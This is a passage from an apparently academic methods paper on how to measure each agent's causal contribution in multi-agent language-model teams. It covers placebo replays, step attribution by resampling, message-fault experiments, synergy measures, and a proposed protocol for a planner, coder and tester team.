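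Canale and Soulis use placebo runs to test how well models repair other agents' failures. A model reads a failed run and names one step and a replacement action. The software restores the run to that step, inserts the action, and lets the original agent continue. The score is

repair = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

where Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement and a_t is the agent's original action. Each sum covers k = 5 continuations. The second term is the placebo, which removes the agent's own chance of recovering and any effect of the restart.

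The placebo has to start from the same step as the intervention. In one failed run, replays that kept the original action succeeded zero times out of five from step 34, three out of five from step 42, and one out of five from step 43. When a model replaced the action at step 42, no replay succeeded. Without the placebo, the replacement would have looked useless, but the comparison suggests it did harm. Five replays are too few to be sure about a single case.

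Canale and Soulis also calibrated their test by replaying each candidate run five times from the step before its first irreversible action, such as a refund. They kept failed runs that succeeded in at most 20% of these replays and successful runs that succeeded in at least 80%. This left 103 of the 143 runs, of which 62 had failed and 41 had succeeded. The retained failures succeeded in only 3.5% of the calibration replays, but in 27.7% of the later replays, which the software started from random steps.

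The different starting points may explain much of that gap, but so may the selection of runs. A run with a true success rate of 40% has about a one in three chance of succeeding at most once in five replays and being misclassified as a stable failure. The calibration replays therefore cannot also serve as the placebo, so Canale and Soulis ran new replays for the score.

Calibration makes effects easier to detect but limits the conclusions to tasks with stable outcomes. A removal experiment that kept only the tasks the intact team almost always solves could hardly show that the team does better without an agent.

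All of these experiments use single agents working with tools. In a team, the software would have to restore every agent's context and memory, any shared files, and any undelivered messages. A placebo for the planner would then resend its original plan and let the coder and tester continue. This would show whether restarting changes how they work, for instance by making the tester stricter than in the original recording.

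### When rerunning one step reruns all the later ones

Shah looks for the step that caused a failure by resampling that step from the same model and running the agent forward. Running the agent forward also resamples every later step, so a harmless early step can seem important.

Suppose an agent reads an order, decides whether to give a refund, and writes a reply. It wrongly decides to refund in 30% of runs, and the researcher has recorded one of those runs. Replaying from the reading step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, even though the agent read the order correctly, because the agent also makes the decision again. Replaying from the decision also gives 30%, while replaying from the reply leaves the rate at 100%.

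Shah attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, which here is the decision. The choice of step depends on the number of reruns, since with enough of them a small effect at a later step would also become clear. Shah validates the method only on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model, it found the right step. When a failure required two steps to go wrong together, a version using Shapley values divided the responsibility almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45.

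A placebo removes this confound in another way. The experimenter redraws the later steps both with the original message and with the changed one, so the effect of redrawing cancels out of the difference between the two outcomes. The remaining difference is the total effect of the change, including the other agents' adaptation.

Shah notes that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in both versions of the run, and leaves this for later work. This method is difficult to apply to language models because the two conversations soon contain different text, and the same random number then selects unrelated words.

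In their study of message faults, Zhou and colleagues used matched runs instead of replay. In the clean runs, messages passed through the same interception software, which left them unchanged, so the software itself could not explain a difference. They also excluded 318 runs that ended before the planned fault could occur. Their measure of damage is

clean-conditional loss = faulty runs that fail although the matched clean run succeeded / all faulty runs whose matched clean run succeeded

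The measured loss still includes ordinary variation between runs. If a team succeeds 80% of the time and a fault has no effect, the expected loss is 20%. This variation matters little for the sequential and hierarchical workflows, where losses exceeded 96%. For the flat workflow, which lost 36.8% to 61.6% depending on the model, a second set of clean runs would show how much of the loss came from the faults.

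Their transcripts also show how some teams recovered. In one set of website administration tasks, the fault removed a table that a tool had returned. In 82 of 110 runs, a later message brought another table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When the fault instead removed the evidence at the final handoff, no agent used a tool again and every run failed. Agents may repeat such lookups even without a fault, so showing that they compensated would require checking that they fetched tables more often in the recovered runs than in the clean runs.

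### Holding the other agents fixed

The simplest way to exclude adaptation is to measure the result before the other agents can respond. In a debate, the researcher can count the votes before anyone reads the changed agent's message, which isolates the effect of its vote. In a pipeline where the changed agent writes a plan, a coder implements it and a tester checks the code, the first output that can be scored is the coder's program, which already reflects the coder's response to the plan. Scoring that program separately still excludes everything the tester does later.

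A researcher can also change one agent and copy the others' later messages from the recording. This isolates the agent's influence that does not pass through the copied messages. In the programming team, copying the program would hide any effect of the planner, so holding one agent fixed at a time is more informative. The coder can write a new program without a plan, and the software can run the tester's recorded test cases on it. The researcher then lets the tester write new tests, and the change in the final score is the tester's adaptation effect.

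The recorded tests can be reused because they can run on any program, as long as the request specifies how to call it. The coder is harder to hold fixed because its job was to turn a plan into a program, and the intact team may never have worked without a plan. In the workflows of *The Trace Is the State*, agents did not send empty messages of their own accord.

The researcher therefore has to choose a stand-in for the coder's unadapted behaviour, and the choice changes how the loss is divided between the direct effect and the adaptation effect. Suppose the full team scores 0.80 and the team without a planner scores 0.74. If the coder gets no plan and an instruction to start coding immediately, the team scores 0.50, so the direct effect is −0.30 and the adaptation effect is +0.24. If the coder gets a short generic plan instead, the team scores 0.65, and the effects are −0.15 and +0.09. The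 total is −0.06 either way. Neither division is the true one, so a paper should state which stand-in it used. Asking a model to imagine the coder's response would not help, given how badly simulated removal predicted real scores.

### Hiding, announcing and undoing the change

Agents may react to the news that a teammate is missing as well as to the loss of its work. A researcher could separate the two effects by running the team with and without the plan, and with and without a notice that the planner is unavailable. Sending the notice while the planner is working normally would isolate the effect of the news. Berdoz and colleagues similarly mentioned possible adversaries to teams that had none, which made agreement less likely.

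Even if the other agents are not told about a removal, they may notice the gap. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, failures caused by a lost evidence message always produced an immediate sign of trouble, while 76.2% of failures caused by incomplete messages produced no immediate sign. To hide a removal, a researcher would have to fill the gap with something plausible, which turns the removal into a replacement.

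How a message is removed may not always matter. In the mathematics team, the experimenters could not distinguish the results of deleting the Reasoner's message from those of replacing it with a fixed placeholder. But the Actor could read the problem and solve it alone, so agents that depend more on a missing message might respond differently.

Clearing the other agents' memories between tasks would limit their adaptation to a single task. Restoring the original agent would show whether the adaptation lasts. If the coder keeps checking every plan after a faulty planner returns to normal, the researcher can clear the coder's memory and test again. If the checking stops only then, the coder's record of past errors caused it, not the planner's current behavior. Agents in Chen's password games stayed suspicious long after a teammate's last mistake, which suggests that the coder's checking could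 persist in this way.

### Evidence that needs no removal

Riedl's number-guessing game leaves every agent in place, so there is no intervention for the agents to adapt to. Riedl instead tests for synergy in their ordinary behaviour. A simple example of synergy is that one of two coin tosses gives no information about whether they match, but both together determine the answer.

In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers, with 200 groups for each of the three sets of instructions. One of Riedl's measures is

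S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

where V_t is the group's error in round t, X_k,t is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate guesses do in total. A negative S is inconclusive. If the ten agents all provide the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, which can hide real synergy.

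Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One broke the link between the guesses and the agents that made them. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Synergy exceeded chance under all three sets of instructions. But the guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error only in groups told to think about what others might do.

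Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions, so the method detected differences in coordination that the scores did not show. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better.

The test is much less informative about a single group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had individually significant results at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce, and the strong result came from combining all the groups. The evidence also comes from only one task, and some of the measures cover only pairs of agents, so they miss synergy among three or more. A programming team would be harder to study because the researcher would have to reduce each message to a few categories, such as whether the tester approved the program, and collect many rounds of messages.

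Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should use this approach for any claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts. They divide the information that two agents provide about a result as follows:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

According to their guidelines, synergy in observed behaviour does not establish what an intervention would do, and claims about mechanisms need support from removal experiments or fitted models. Riedl's experiment randomised the instructions, so it shows that they affect coordination, but not what would happen if an agent were missing.

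Riedl and Rosas expect redundant information to survive the loss of a part and synergistic information to be fragile. A researcher could measure both in an intact team, predict which removals would do the most damage, and then remove agents to test the prediction.

### A protocol for the planner, coder and tester

The following protocol combines these designs for a team whose three agents read a shared conversation.

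1. **Define the behaviour to test.** The researcher states in advance that the coder should work from the request, the plan and the latest test report, and chooses a stand-in for its unadapted behaviour.
2. **Record intact runs.** The team attempts 200 tasks with hidden tests. The software saves every input and output, and takes a snapshot after each plan, before anyone has read it.
3. **Run the placebo.** From each snapshot, the team continues five times with the original plan.
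4. **Remove the plan in stages.** The team continues five times in each of the other conditions in the table below. "Fixed" means that the coder has an instruction to start coding immediately, or that the tester's recorded tests replace new ones.
5. **Substitute the plan.** The planner writes three more plans for each task, and the team continues from each. This shows how much the quality of a plan matters when one is present.
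6. **Test the agents' habits.** The researcher compares the coder's programs after different histories, as described below.

The scores in this table are invented:

| Plan | Coder | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (placebo) | Free | Free | 0.80 |
| Original | Fixed | Fixed | 0.80 |
| None | Fixed | Fixed | 0.50 |
| None | Free | Fixed | 0.62 |
| None | Free | Free | 0.70 |

The second row is a check that the extra instruction and the recorded tests do no harm themselves. Losing the plan causes a loss of 0.30 before the other agents adapt. The coder's adaptation recovers 0.12 of this and the tester's another 0.08, which leaves a total loss of 0.10. The researcher should also let the tester adapt before the coder, because each agent's adaptation may depend on the other's, and the order may change how much of the recovery is credited to each.

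With 200 tasks and five continuations of each, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of at most about 2.2 points on those tasks. The tester's 8-point effect would therefore be clearly distinguishable from noise, but a 3-point effect would not.

These scores measure contribution, but testing whether the coder is a separate part requires two histories of earlier tasks, one with a normal planner and one with a faulty planner. After each history, the coder receives the same new request, plan and test report, and writes several programs. Another model then classifies each program by the history that came before it, without being given the answer. If it is right about half the time, the test provides no evidence that the planner's faults changed the coder's habits. If it does much better, the researcher can clear the coder's memory and repeat the comparison to see whether the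 change came from that memory.

Researchers can use the same snapshots to test for re-coupling. They remove one failure from the tester's report, both with and without the plan present, and measure how much the coder's next program changes in each case. A larger change without the plan would mean that the coder had come to depend more on the tester.
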